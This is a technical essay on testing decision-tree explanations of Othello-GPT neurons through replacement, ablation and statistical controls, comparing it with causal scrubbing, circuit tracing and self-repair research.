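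$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A square adds a lot to the total if it was likely before and is very unlikely after.

In the invented position below, C0, C5, F2 and G6 are legal and H1 is not. The original network gives each legal move a probability of 0.25.

| After the intervention | C0 | C5 | F2 | G6 | H1 | KL divergence | Accurate? |
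|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Uneven | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 | yes |
| G6 almost lost | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.60 | yes |
| G6 falls below H1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.78 | no |

Accuracy changes only in the last row, although the network had already almost stopped predicting G6 in the row above. Illegal squares start with a probability near zero, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above all of them. Singh and colleagues point out this weakness when discussing a later experiment. High accuracy after a replacement is therefore weak evidence unless the KL divergence is also low.

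### The results

When the trees replaced the neurons, accuracy remained high and KL divergence low. When Singh and colleagues instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average values, the network's performance dropped sharply. They plot these results as curves and don't give the values in the text, so exact figures aren't available here. They conclude that the trees capture the neurons' essential function and that the neurons are causally important to the network.

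The ablations did the most damage in layers 5 and 6. This fits earlier evidence that these layers detect the patterns that make moves legal, but there are two other reasons to expect it. Layers 5 and 6 contain more neurons above the cutoff, so ablating them removes more of the network. They also come near the end, which leaves only layer 7 to correct the damage. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer would help separate these explanations.

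In the ablations, the network performed much worse with the neurons set to their averages, so it needs these neurons as a group. If it had worked just as well, its good performance with the trees would have shown only that it can do without them. The ablations don't show that the network needs each neuron, because a few hundred important ones could account for most of the drop.

### What this adds to R-squared

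R-squared doesn't account for whether a tree's errors affect the predicted moves. A tree that misses 30% of a neuron's variance could be missing the part that decides whether C0 is legal, or only small variations that later layers don't use. The replacement results suggest that most of what the trees miss is this unused variation, at least on average.

Running the network with all the trees at once also reveals errors that many trees share, which R-squared can miss because it scores each tree on its own neuron. Suppose 100 neurons all affect the logit of C0, and replacing any one of them typically shifts that logit by 0.1. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total shift is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1. But the total can reach 10 if all 100 trees miss the same rare pattern and their errors point the same way. Each tree could have the same R-squared in both cases.

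It is less clear that errors stay small as they pass through the layers. The trees read the true board, not the residual stream. Suppose the replacements in layers 0 to 4 damaged the stream so badly that it no longer indicated who owns D1. A real neuron in layer 5 would respond wrongly, but a tree there would still receive the correct owner from outside the network. Each replaced layer therefore puts correct information about the board back into the stream, which can hide damage done by earlier layers.

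The runs that replace only early layers are less affected by this problem, because the real neurons in layers 5 and 6 then receive the replaced layers' output. But fewer neurons in early layers have a good tree, so these runs also change less of the network. The trees that Singh and colleagues trained on the probe directions would have been a more demanding test, because they would take the altered residual stream as input and pass errors on, as real neurons do.

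### What any good predictor would pass

The rest of the network receives only the number that replaces the neuron's activation, so the test does not depend on how that number was produced. For example, if we recorded every neuron's activation on a set of games and played the recordings back on the same games, the network's output would not change. The recordings would therefore pass the test perfectly without explaining anything about the neurons.

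The same gap lets rules based on correlated features pass the test. In the earlier example with 1,000 positions, the rules "D1 flipped" and "D1 is theirs" differed at only 10. Replacing the neuron with the wrong rule would introduce errors only at those 10 positions. Even if the network then predicted an illegal move at all 10, its accuracy would fall by one percentage point. The toy transcoders that reproduced a network's outputs by a different route would pass for the same reason.

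Replacement also keeps each neuron's real output weights, so it can support a claim about when a neuron fires but doesn't test which moves the neuron promotes. Ablating the neurons for a single pattern is meant to test that.

The experiment replaced only neurons that their trees predicted well, which further limits the result. It provides little evidence about the 1,135 neurons in layer 5 that kept their real activations, and those neurons may have compensated for some of the trees' errors. Lowering the cutoff in steps until every neuron is replaced would show how well the network can run on rules alone.

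### Controls that would sharpen the test

Mean ablation is a weak baseline for a tree with an R-squared above 0.7. A closer match would be the real activation plus random noise with 30% of the neuron's variance. This baseline also has an R-squared of 0.7, but its errors are unrelated to the board. If the trees do less damage than the noise, their errors fall mostly where they have little effect on the network's output. More damage than the noise would mean that the trees have errors in common that do affect the output. Equal damage would suggest that the network tolerates errors of this size, in which case the result adds little to the fit scores.

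Another control would use equally accurate predictors built on different features, such as a second set of trees trained without the flipped features and a third trained without the features for mine and theirs. If two sets have the same R-squared and preserve the network's output equally well, the replacement test cannot show which features the neurons use.

The most direct way to tell two rules apart is to score them only where they disagree. A test set of 500 games has roughly 30,000 positions, so rules that disagree at 1% of positions would differ at about 300. At these positions, one could replace the neuron with each rule in turn and measure which replacement keeps the network's output closer to the original. If the rules never disagree in ordinary games, researchers have to make them disagree by changing the network's activations.

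### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, an older procedure published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also tests a hypothesis by substituting activations, but it takes the replacements from the network itself. A hypothesis about a network implies which activations are interchangeable. If the hypothesis is right, swapping them should leave the network's performance unchanged.

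A hypothesis in this framework consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of what the network supposedly computes, and a mapping between the two. In Redwood Research's example, part A of a network supposedly checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so researchers should be able to replace A's activation on one with its activation on the other. If the third number is irrelevant under the hypothesis, they can also replace anything that depends only on it with its value on a random input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run.

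For the rule "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine", a simple version would take a position where the rule holds and give the neuron its real activation from another position where the rule holds. It would treat positions where the rule fails in the same way. This is a harder test than inserting a tree's prediction. A tree predicts the average activation in a leaf, so its expected squared error is the variance within the leaf, σ². A random activation *a′* from the same leaf varies too, which doubles the error:

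$$E\big[(a-a')^2\big] = 2\sigma^2$$

For a tree with an R-squared of 0.7, replacing the neuron with the tree's prediction gives an error of 30% of the neuron's total variance, while swapping activations within leaves gives 60%. Swapping therefore produces a larger error when a rule is too loose. Nanda's neuron often had a negative activation even when its three-square pattern was present, so swapping among those positions would frequently replace a strong activation with none.

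Redwood Research also criticises zero and mean ablation. Both can put a network into states that never occur on real inputs, with unpredictable effects on its performance, and both remove the normal variation in activations. A large drop in performance may therefore come partly from the unusual state rather than the missing information. This concern applies to the comparison runs of Singh and colleagues, which held over 900 neurons at constant values in layer 5 alone. Redwood Research recommends replacing the activations with those from another, randomly chosen input. Each activation then has a realistic value but no longer carries information about the current position. If all the neurons take their values from the same other position, their combination is realistic as well.

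Causal scrubbing can test a mechanism only in as much detail as the hypothesis provides. A reply to the post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of two sorting algorithms. A hypothesis that treats sorting as a single step fits a network whether it uses quicksort or mergesort. A hypothesis that divides quicksort into several steps and matches each to a part of the network should fail the test if the network actually uses mergesort. The rules from decision trees are single-step hypotheses, so testing more than the final activation would require specifying where the network represents each condition and where it combines them. Even then, the method cannot eliminate every wrong hypothesis, as Redwood Research acknowledges.

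### Perturbing a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic made a much larger replacement, training a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model. Unlike the true-board trees in Othello-GPT, the transcoder's features read a residual stream that earlier replacements have already altered, so errors can build up.

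The largest version, with 10 million features, agreed with the original model on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. The team had chosen fairly hard cases, in which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. This figure is not comparable with the Othello-GPT results, because in that work more than half the neurons in layer 5 stayed in place and the trees received the true board.

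To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer copy, the local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at their original values, then add the transcoder's errors back in as constants. The copy matches the original's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features describe the mechanism, because adding back the errors would produce it for any transcoder. Similarly, adding each tree's error back at every position in Othello-GPT would restore the network's exact output, even if the trees were useless.

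Ameisen and colleagues therefore test mechanistic faithfulness by changing something inside both models and comparing the effects. After such a change, the added constants no longer guarantee a match, because they correct only the errors that occur on the prompt without the change.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how strongly the features influence one another on a given prompt. To test these graphs, the team ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation between the predicted influences and the measured effects was 0.72. The graph is thus a fairly good guide to which effects are large, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how well it predicts their size.

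The team also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They perturbed it and the original model at a single token, either by changing an earlier feature or by adding a vector to the stream, and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the size of the real change, most of it comes from a difference in direction, because a vector at a cosine of 0.8 to its target has a relative error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever its length.

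Over further layers, the direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its size could become very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in size comes from holding the rescaling steps fixed. Transcoders restricted to one layer at a time had similar cosine similarities, so the cross-layer design is not the only source of the problem.

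Successful perturbations also need careful interpretation. With attention patterns fixed, a feature's direct effect on another feature follows almost automatically from how the graph is built. The real test is whether the predicted indirect effects appear, for example whether inhibiting feature A weakens B and thereby also weakens C. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. They describe this validation as very coarse.

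A comparable test for a rule in Othello-GPT would be easier to interpret, because the rule makes an exact prediction. For example, if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, then editing the residual stream along the probe direction so that D1 becomes mine should switch the neuron off. The edit doesn't change the true board, so a tree that takes the true board as input would give the same output as before. The comparison therefore needs either a tree whose inputs come from the probe directions or the rule applied to the edited board.

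Making the edit at different layers would help show where the three conditions are combined. If changing D1 just before layer 5's MLP block switches off a neuron in that block, the neuron probably reads the owner of D1 directly from the residual stream. If the neuron responds only when the edit happens several layers earlier, an earlier component has probably already combined the three conditions, and the neuron passes on the result. Neither a fit score nor replacing the neuron with its tree on ordinary games can distinguish these cases. Singh and colleagues report no test of this kind.

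## Ablating the neurons a rule names

Ablating neurons can test which moves they promote, which replacing them with a tree could not do. Suppose that, according to their rules, some neurons fire when C0 is legal along a diagonal. Setting those neurons to zero should lower the predicted probability of C0 when the diagonal pattern is present, but have little effect when C0 is legal only along a row.

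### Pattern neurons and layer 7

Lin and colleagues tried a simpler version of this test in 2024. They treated each neuron as on when its activation exceeded a threshold, and searched for neurons whose firing matched a group of board patterns. Over 60,000 positions, 610 neurons matched a group with an F1 above 0.99. They counted a neuron only if all its patterns made the same move legal. Without this condition, a neuron active at every position would count as an excellent detector for the group of all 1,036 patterns, because almost every position contains at least one of them. In layers 4 to 6 alone, the neurons that passed covered 75.2% of the patterns.

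They then ablated each pattern neuron on a set of games that contained its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, ablation lowered the probability of the move by 1.5% on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03%. These are probably percentage points, since a gain of 0.03 points on each of the 59 other squares adds up to about 1.8 points, close to the 1.5 that the move loses. In layer 7, ablation raised the move's probability by 15% on average.

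The layer 7 neurons therefore suppress the moves whose patterns they detect. Nearly all their output weights point strongly against the logit of the corresponding move. A layer 5 neuron and a layer 7 neuron can both detect a C0 pattern with an F1 above 0.99 while the first promotes C0 and the second suppresses it.

Lin and colleagues suspect that the suppression comes from training on random games, which rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves. Suppose each pattern adds 3 to the logit of its move. A square legal along two lines then gets 6 and a square legal along one line gets 3, so the first is e³, or about 20, times as likely. A late neuron that subtracts 3 when both patterns are present would make the two equal. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found something similar in a language model, where late MLP layers lower the logit of the token that is currently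 most likely.

A search for every neuron whose rule contains a given pattern can return both promoters and suppressors, and zeroing them together lets their effects partly cancel. Singh and colleagues don't specify whether the neurons they ablated for a pattern include any from layer 7.

### Two patterns for each square

Singh and colleagues compared two reasons the same move can be legal. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked one three-square pattern as the target and another as the control. For C0, the target could be the diagonal pattern through D1 and E2, and the control could be the row pattern through C1 and C2.

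They looked up the neurons whose rules are true for the target pattern. From 500 test games, they selected the positions with the target but not the control, and the positions with the control but not the target. They set those neurons to zero in both groups and measured how far the probability of the move fell.

The move and the ablated neurons are the same in both groups, and only the reason the move is legal differs. If the neurons promoted C0 whenever it was empty, or whenever it was legal, the fall should be about the same in both groups.

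Squares near the centre fill up earlier, so patterns near the centre and patterns near the edge tend to occur at different stages of the game. To limit this difference, the team matched the two patterns by their Manhattan distance (steps along rows and columns) from the four central squares, using one diagonal pattern pointing towards the centre and one pattern along a row or column. Under the usual definition of this distance, the match can't be exact for every square. From the corner A0, for example, the diagonal pattern ends on C2, two steps from the centre, while the row pattern ends on A2, four steps away.

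The team also chose at random which of the two patterns was the target and which was the control. Any general difference between diagonals and straight lines should therefore roughly cancel out over 60 squares, even where the distances differ.

### How large the effect is

The table gives the main results, first for all 60 squares and then for the 48 outside the middle 4 × 4 block. Each ratio is the target value divided by the control value.

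| Measure | Target, 60 squares | Control | Ratio | Target, 48 squares | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 2.2 | 1.854 | 0.682 | 2.7 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 1.8 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
| Cases below 10% of original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 3.1 | 34.4% | 7.9% | 4.4 |
| Cases below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 3.1 | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
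| Cases below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 3.9 | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10.1 |

Every measure shows a larger effect in the target condition, as the rules predict, but how much larger depends heavily on the measure. In their abstract, Singh and colleagues report "approximately 5-10 fold stronger degradation" for the targeted patterns. That range fits the two strictest thresholds on the 48 outer squares, where the ratios are 6.0 and 10.1. Over all 60 squares, every ratio is below 4. On either set of squares, the average fall in probability is only about twice as large in the target condition.

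Stricter thresholds tend to produce larger ratios for the same underlying difference. Suppose the falls in logit follow bell curves with the averages found on the outer squares, 1.85 for the target condition and 0.68 for the control, and a standard deviation of 1.5 in both. A move's probability drops below a tenth of its original value when its logit falls by about 2.3, and below a hundredth when it falls by about 4.6. The target condition would then pass the tenth threshold 2.7 times as often as the control, and the hundredth threshold 7.4 times as often. A tenfold ratio at the strictest threshold is therefore compatible with a modest difference in the average fall.

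The average fall in probability has the opposite weakness, because a move can't lose more probability than it had. If a position has ten legal moves, each starts at about 0.1. Once the ablation has lowered a move's probability by 0.09, lowering its logit much further adds almost nothing to the average.

After the ablation, 65.6% of the targeted moves on the outer squares keep more than a tenth of their original probability. Across all 60 squares, the figure is 71.3%.

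### Why legal-move accuracy hardly moves

Legal-move accuracy falls by only 0.16 percentage points in the target condition on the outer squares and by 0.065 points in the control. But 7.7% of the targeted moves on those squares drop below a hundredth of their original probability.

In an example from Singh and colleagues, ablation lowers the logit of D1, a legal move, from 8.56 to 4.05, while the logits of the illegal squares stay near 2.2. If the position has eight legal moves whose logits all start at 8.56, and the other seven logits do not change, D1 keeps only about 1.3% of its original probability. The prediction still counts as accurate because D1 ranks above every illegal square.

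In a second example, the logit of D1 ends at 2.60, while the illegal squares are at 2.26. If the logit started from the same level, D1 would keep only about 0.3% of its probability, but the prediction would still count as accurate. Accuracy changes only in a third example, where D1 falls to 1.61 and drops out of the top eight. The team added the 1%, 5% and 10% thresholds because accuracy can miss such large drops in probability.

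### Why most moves survive

Singh and colleagues take the incomplete effect as a sign that they are missing other prediction mechanisms, but part of it may have a simpler cause in how the positions were selected. For each square, 15 to 18 patterns can make a move there legal, and the selection, as described, rules out only the control pattern. At some target positions, a third pattern must also make the move legal, so the move should stay likely after the ablation even if the rules are perfect. Keeping only the positions where the target pattern is the only one present would remove these cases.

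The rules probably also miss some of the relevant neurons. Some neurons have no close-fitting tree, and others may have a rule that leaves out the target pattern. Several neurons seem to contribute to the effect of each pattern. Lin and colleagues found an average fall of 1.5 points when they assessed neurons one by one, while zeroing a whole group lowers the probability by about 6 points. Any neuron in the group that the search misses continues to promote the move.

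The search can also return too many neurons. A neuron with the one-condition rule "C0 is empty" meets the search criteria, because that condition holds whenever the diagonal pattern does. So does a neuron whose rule joins the diagonal and row patterns with OR. Such neurons are probably common, since Lin and colleagues found that pattern neurons often respond to a group of patterns for the same move. Zeroing them also lowers C0's probability in the control positions, as their rules predict, so the fall of 0.031 there is not evidence against the rules. Repeating the test without the neurons whose rules also hold for the control pattern would give a cleaner comparison.

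### Self-repair

Other parts of the network may also compensate for the ablated neurons. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer changed its output and made up for part of the effect. They named this the Hydra effect and found it even in models trained without dropout. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, so compensation is at least as plausible there.

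Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for individual attention heads. They compared a head's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, with the change in that logit after ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. On average, this repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was rarely complete and varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

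Part of the repair came from the final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the rest of the stream larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Rescaling should distort the logit row of the Othello table more than the probability rows. Suppose every legal move has a logit of 8, the ablated neurons contribute 1 to C0's logit, and ablating them shrinks the stream by 5%. C0's logit then becomes 7/0.95, or about 7.4, so it falls by about 0.6 instead of 1. But the logits of the other legal moves rise to about 8.4, so C0 ends up slightly more than 1 below them. Probabilities depend on these differences, so rescaling does not reduce the drop in C0's probability.

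A second mechanism can also reduce the effect of an ablation. Rushing and Nanda describe an early component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. They call this anti-erasure and found that small sets of neurons often account for much of it, though the neurons differ between prompts.

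The suppressing neurons in layer 7 of Othello-GPT could work this way. If neurons in layer 5 add 3 to C0's logit and a layer 7 neuron reads their output and subtracts 2, zeroing the layer 5 neurons removes both contributions and lowers the logit by 1. If the layer 7 neuron instead detects the pattern from the board directions, it still subtracts 2, and the logit falls by 3. Comparing the layer 5 neurons' direct effect on C0's logit with the measured fall would distinguish these cases. The direct effect is easy to compute from the activations and output weights, but Singh and colleagues don't report it.

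Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is opposition that was there all along. They studied four language models judging whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from the normal value (λ = 1) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much each of 81 later components, such as single neurons, contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, a straight line described the contribution *E*:

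$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the main neurons carry no signal in either direction, and γ is the slope. For 52 of the 68 components, γ was negative, so they pushed against the main neurons' signal and pushed less as it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. A component that switched on only after a loss would have produced a flat line followed by a rise.

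Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. The new results don't settle the question, because they come mainly from one task, measured at a single token, and from components chosen for their readable output weights. They do suggest a way to study layer 7 of Othello-GPT, which is to lower the activations of the layer 5 neurons in steps and check whether the suppression weakens in proportion.

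### What a zero means to the network

Setting an activation to zero removes information, but it can also add some. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these effects deletion and spoofing. A replacement value may make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the other activations and produce a state that never occurred in training.

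To limit spoofing, they replace activations with the constant that does the least damage instead of with zero. Any constant removes all the information a component carries about the input, so any extra damage from a different constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on the language model GPT-2 Small, using sentences it has to complete with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the average activation. Most of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component therefore came from the choice of replacement value.

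These figures need not apply to pattern neurons, for which zero has a natural meaning. If a neuron's activation is 2 when its pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, setting it to zero gives later layers the usual signal for "no pattern". Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose. With *m* as the midpoint between the two normal activations and Δ as the "absent" value minus the "present" value, replacing the activation with *v* gives the dose

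$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

For this neuron, *m* is 1 and Δ is −2, so setting it to zero is a dose of −1, which matches its "absent" state. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 has the same Δ but a midpoint of 2, so setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past its "absent" state and outside its usual range. Zeroing a mixed group of neurons therefore gives them different doses.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends replacing ablated activations with averages or values from other inputs, which keep a network closer to its usual activations than zeros do. For a neuron that is rarely active, using the average instead of zero makes little difference. If the activation is 2 at 3% of positions and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.06. The choice matters more for neurons that are active at most positions.

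Setting all the selected neurons to zero may produce an unnatural combination of activations, even if each zero is normal on its own. The residual stream still encodes D1 as theirs and E2 as mine, but every selected neuron is at zero, as if the diagonal pattern were absent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that such unnatural states can activate dormant pathways, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. Copying the neurons' activations from a position where C0 is legal along the row would at least give them a combination that occurs in real games.

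### Separating the pattern from the disturbance

The control positions don't show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network in general. If the rules fit, the selected neurons fire at the target positions and are mostly inactive at the control positions, so zeroing them changes the residual stream much more at the target positions. This difference alone could cause some of the gap between the target and control results, even if the neurons had no special connection with the move.

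The other legal moves at the same position would be a better control, because they undergo the same disturbance. If C0 falls and the others don't, the neurons affect C0 specifically. Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison by measuring the average change on all other squares, though that average includes both legal and illegal moves.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, used this control in an experiment on an eight-layer transformer that solves Sudoku. They found 91 neurons in the final MLP block that each fire when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, they took the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill and set them to their average activations.

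The logit of the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.41 (standard error 0.08), and its probability fell by 0.585. The logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. Both measurements come from the same run on the same board, so a general disturbance can't explain the difference.

The effect is much cleaner than in Othello-GPT, partly because the Sudoku model has only one or two such neurons per cell. They are also in the last MLP block, so no later layer can compensate. The result shows that ablation can isolate a neuron's role when few neurons share the task, but we can't infer from it how the Othello rules would perform on the same test.

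Another useful control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated the parts of language models that seemed responsible for each of six tasks, and compared the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size and the sets for the other tasks. With whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating the task's own set usually did more damage than ablating a random one. But under one of the two selection methods, it lowered accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' sets. Doing more damage than a random set was therefore not enough to show that the parts were specific to the task.

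Sets of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's set. An average over Othello positions could similarly hide that the network uses different neurons in different games. For a pattern ablation, the random neurons should come from the same layers as the neurons the rule names and fire about as strongly at the target positions, because otherwise zeroing them would disturb the network less.

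### What a confidence interval requires

Singh and colleagues give averages without confidence intervals, so the table doesn't show how much the ratios might change with other games. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) sets out the requirements for an interval around an intervention effect.

Researchers need to state which inputs and interventions the average covers. For Othello-GPT, this includes how they sample games, patterns and positions, and what value replaces the activations. These choices can change the conclusion. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a pruned image classifier agreed with the original in 99% of tests when the interventions swapped about a tenth of its remaining hidden units between images, but in 69% when they swapped about half.

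The score must also have known limits. Probabilities and yes/no outcomes, such as "below 1% of the original probability", lie between 0 and 1, but a fall in logit has no fixed limit. For *n* independent tests, with *n* fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

$$|\hat{\theta} - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where θ is the true average and θ̂ the measured one. For a 95% interval, δ is 0.05.

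The margin of error depends heavily on the number of independent tests. With 10,000, it is 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to separate the target from the control on the outer squares, where 7.7% and 0.76% of moves, respectively, fall below the strictest threshold. But positions from the same game resemble one another. If each of the 500 games counts as one test with a score between 0 and 1, the margin grows to 6.1 points and the intervals overlap, running from 1.6% to 13.8% for the target and from 0 to 6.9% for the control.

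The difference may still be real, since Hoeffding's bound is cautious and ignores how much the scores actually vary. Asiaee also uses a method that adapts to the observed variation, and it often reached the same conclusions with 10 to 30 times fewer tests. Researchers could narrow the interval further with a paired comparison, ablating the selected neurons and a random set at the same position and averaging the differences. They can't pair the target and control conditions this way because each position has only one of the two patterns.

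The guarantee no longer holds if experimenters check results during the experiment and stop when they look good. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. The simplest version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²*n*²), which at 500 games widens the margin from 6.1 to 12.9 points.

Choosing the best of several candidates also requires a correction. The simplest is to divide δ by the number of candidates, which works if researchers list the candidates before seeing the data. None of these methods can show whether the score measures the right thing. A precise estimate of the effect of zeroing would still include any spoofing.

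### The central squares

The choice of the 48 outer squares raises a selection problem, because Singh and colleagues made it after testing all 60 squares and finding poor results for the 12 around the centre. They report averages with and without those 12. At the strictest threshold, excluding them raises the target share from 5.8% to 7.7% and halves the control share, which increases the ratio of target to control from 3.9 to 10.1.

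The team suggests that the central squares share more of their neurons. This is plausible, since many lines run through the centre, and ablating a neuron that serves several patterns would affect both conditions. Legal-move accuracy fits this explanation. It falls by 0.59 points in the target condition and 0.30 in the control when the central squares are included, and both drops are several times as large as those on the outer squares.

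The two sets of averages are hard to reconcile, however. If every square counted equally, the central squares' share below the strictest threshold would have to be −1.8% to bring the overall figure down from 7.7% to 5.8%, which is impossible. The averages may instead give more weight to squares with more matching positions, in which case the central squares supplied at least roughly a quarter of the target positions. Or the two versions may have used different random assignments of the patterns. Results for each square would settle this and show whether the effect declines gradually towards the centre or stops abruptly at the edge of the 4 × 4 block.

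The team chose the exclusion after seeing the results, so the figures for all 60 squares are the safer estimate of how well the rules predict the effects of ablation. The tenfold ratio is a hypothesis about the outer squares. Testing it would require a new set of games and a new random assignment of patterns, with the 48 squares and the 1% threshold fixed in advance.

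## What the checks establish together

A rule can pass any one of these checks and still be wrong. Fit scores don't use the network's weights, probe agreement doesn't depend on how a rule combines its features, and the interventions average over many neurons. Combining the checks helps only if a wrong rule that passes one is likely to fail another.

### Rival explanations of a good score

Suppose the rule "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine" fits a neuron in layer 5 with an R-squared of 0.8. That score is compatible with the obvious reading, that the neuron detects this pattern on the board and makes C0 a more likely move, but also with the six rival hypotheses in the table.

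| Rival hypothesis | Evidence that could expose it | Status after the tests by Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is accidental | Fit on new games | Practically ruled out |
| The rule uses a correlated feature | Fit at positions where the two features differ, input weights, edits to one feature | Less likely, but open for any single rule |
| The neuron carries the information but the model ignores it | Ablation | Ruled out for the neurons as a group |
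| The neuron acts in the opposite direction | Output weights, ablation of the neuron alone | Open for any single neuron |
| Other neurons do the same job | Ablation of the neuron alone and together with the others | Open |
| A different mechanism produces the same activation | Edits to each condition at several layers | Untested |

An accidental fit is very unlikely because the trees are so small. A tree with 15 splits, each chosen from 320 features, would reach an R-squared of only about 0.03 on pure noise, even if each of the 6,000 games counted as a single observation. The trial that Singh and colleagues used to choose the number of games is also evidence against one. It used binary trees of depth 8, which can overfit far more easily than trees of depth 4, yet adding training games barely improved their scores on new games.

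If ablating a single neuron leaves C0's probability unchanged, the model may not use that neuron, or other neurons may have the same effect. Distinguishing these cases requires ablating the suspected backups too. If the probability falls only when the neuron and its backups are all set to zero, they share the same function. The rule may then accurately describe when the neuron fires, but the model does not depend on this particular neuron.

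Even running all three checks carefully on every neuron would not rule out two of the rival explanations. The checks can't rule out a correlated feature if it almost always matches the right one in ordinary games and the two probe directions overlap. They also can't rule out a different mechanism, because none of them compares the steps that lead to the activation.

### How independent the checks are

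Suppose that 20% of wrong rules pass each check. If the checks are independent, only 0.8% pass all three. Suppose instead that 10% of wrong rules have a flaw that no check can detect, and the others pass each check independently one time in nine. Each check still passes 20% of wrong rules, but about 10% now pass all three.

The shared vocabulary could cause flaws of this kind. The trees and the probes both describe the board with the same 320 features, so neither has a feature for a property outside that list. For example, a neuron might respond to the number of discs on the board. Because that number is a sum over squares, the neuron's input weights could point against many of the "empty" directions at once. A tree would approximate the count with a few squares that usually fill late, such as "A0 is occupied AND H7 is occupied". Some of those squares would probably be in the neuron's reference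 set, so the rule would gain some probe agreement. Its predictions might also be good enough for the replacement test, even though the rule would be a poor account of a neuron that counts discs.

The explanations also determined which neurons the causal experiments tested. Singh and colleagues replaced only neurons whose trees had an R-squared above 0.7, and they chose neurons for the pattern ablations by looking up their rules. Neither experiment can therefore show that well-fitted neurons have larger or more specific effects than poorly fitted ones. Testing that would require the same ablations on neurons with low scores.

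However, the checks are partly independent, because probe agreement adds evidence from the input weights and the ablations add it from the output weights. Rules with the wrong squares would probably not have produced the gap between target and control patterns.

Averages don't show how often a single neuron passes every check. If 80% of the rules in a group passed each of three checks, the share that passed all three could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. At 60% per check, it could be as low as zero. Singh and colleagues report no table that lists each neuron's fit, probe agreement and ablation effect together. They compare individual neurons only in the ranking for "G2 is flipped", where two of the top four neurons turned out to do something else. They have released their code and trees, so other researchers could calculate all three measures for the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 and check whether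 high values coincide.

### Sparse features on a smaller board

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a partial version of that comparison for a smaller network, a six-layer transformer that Zhang trained on about 5.7 million random games on a 6 × 6 board. On average, 99.62% of the network's top-ranked moves were legal.

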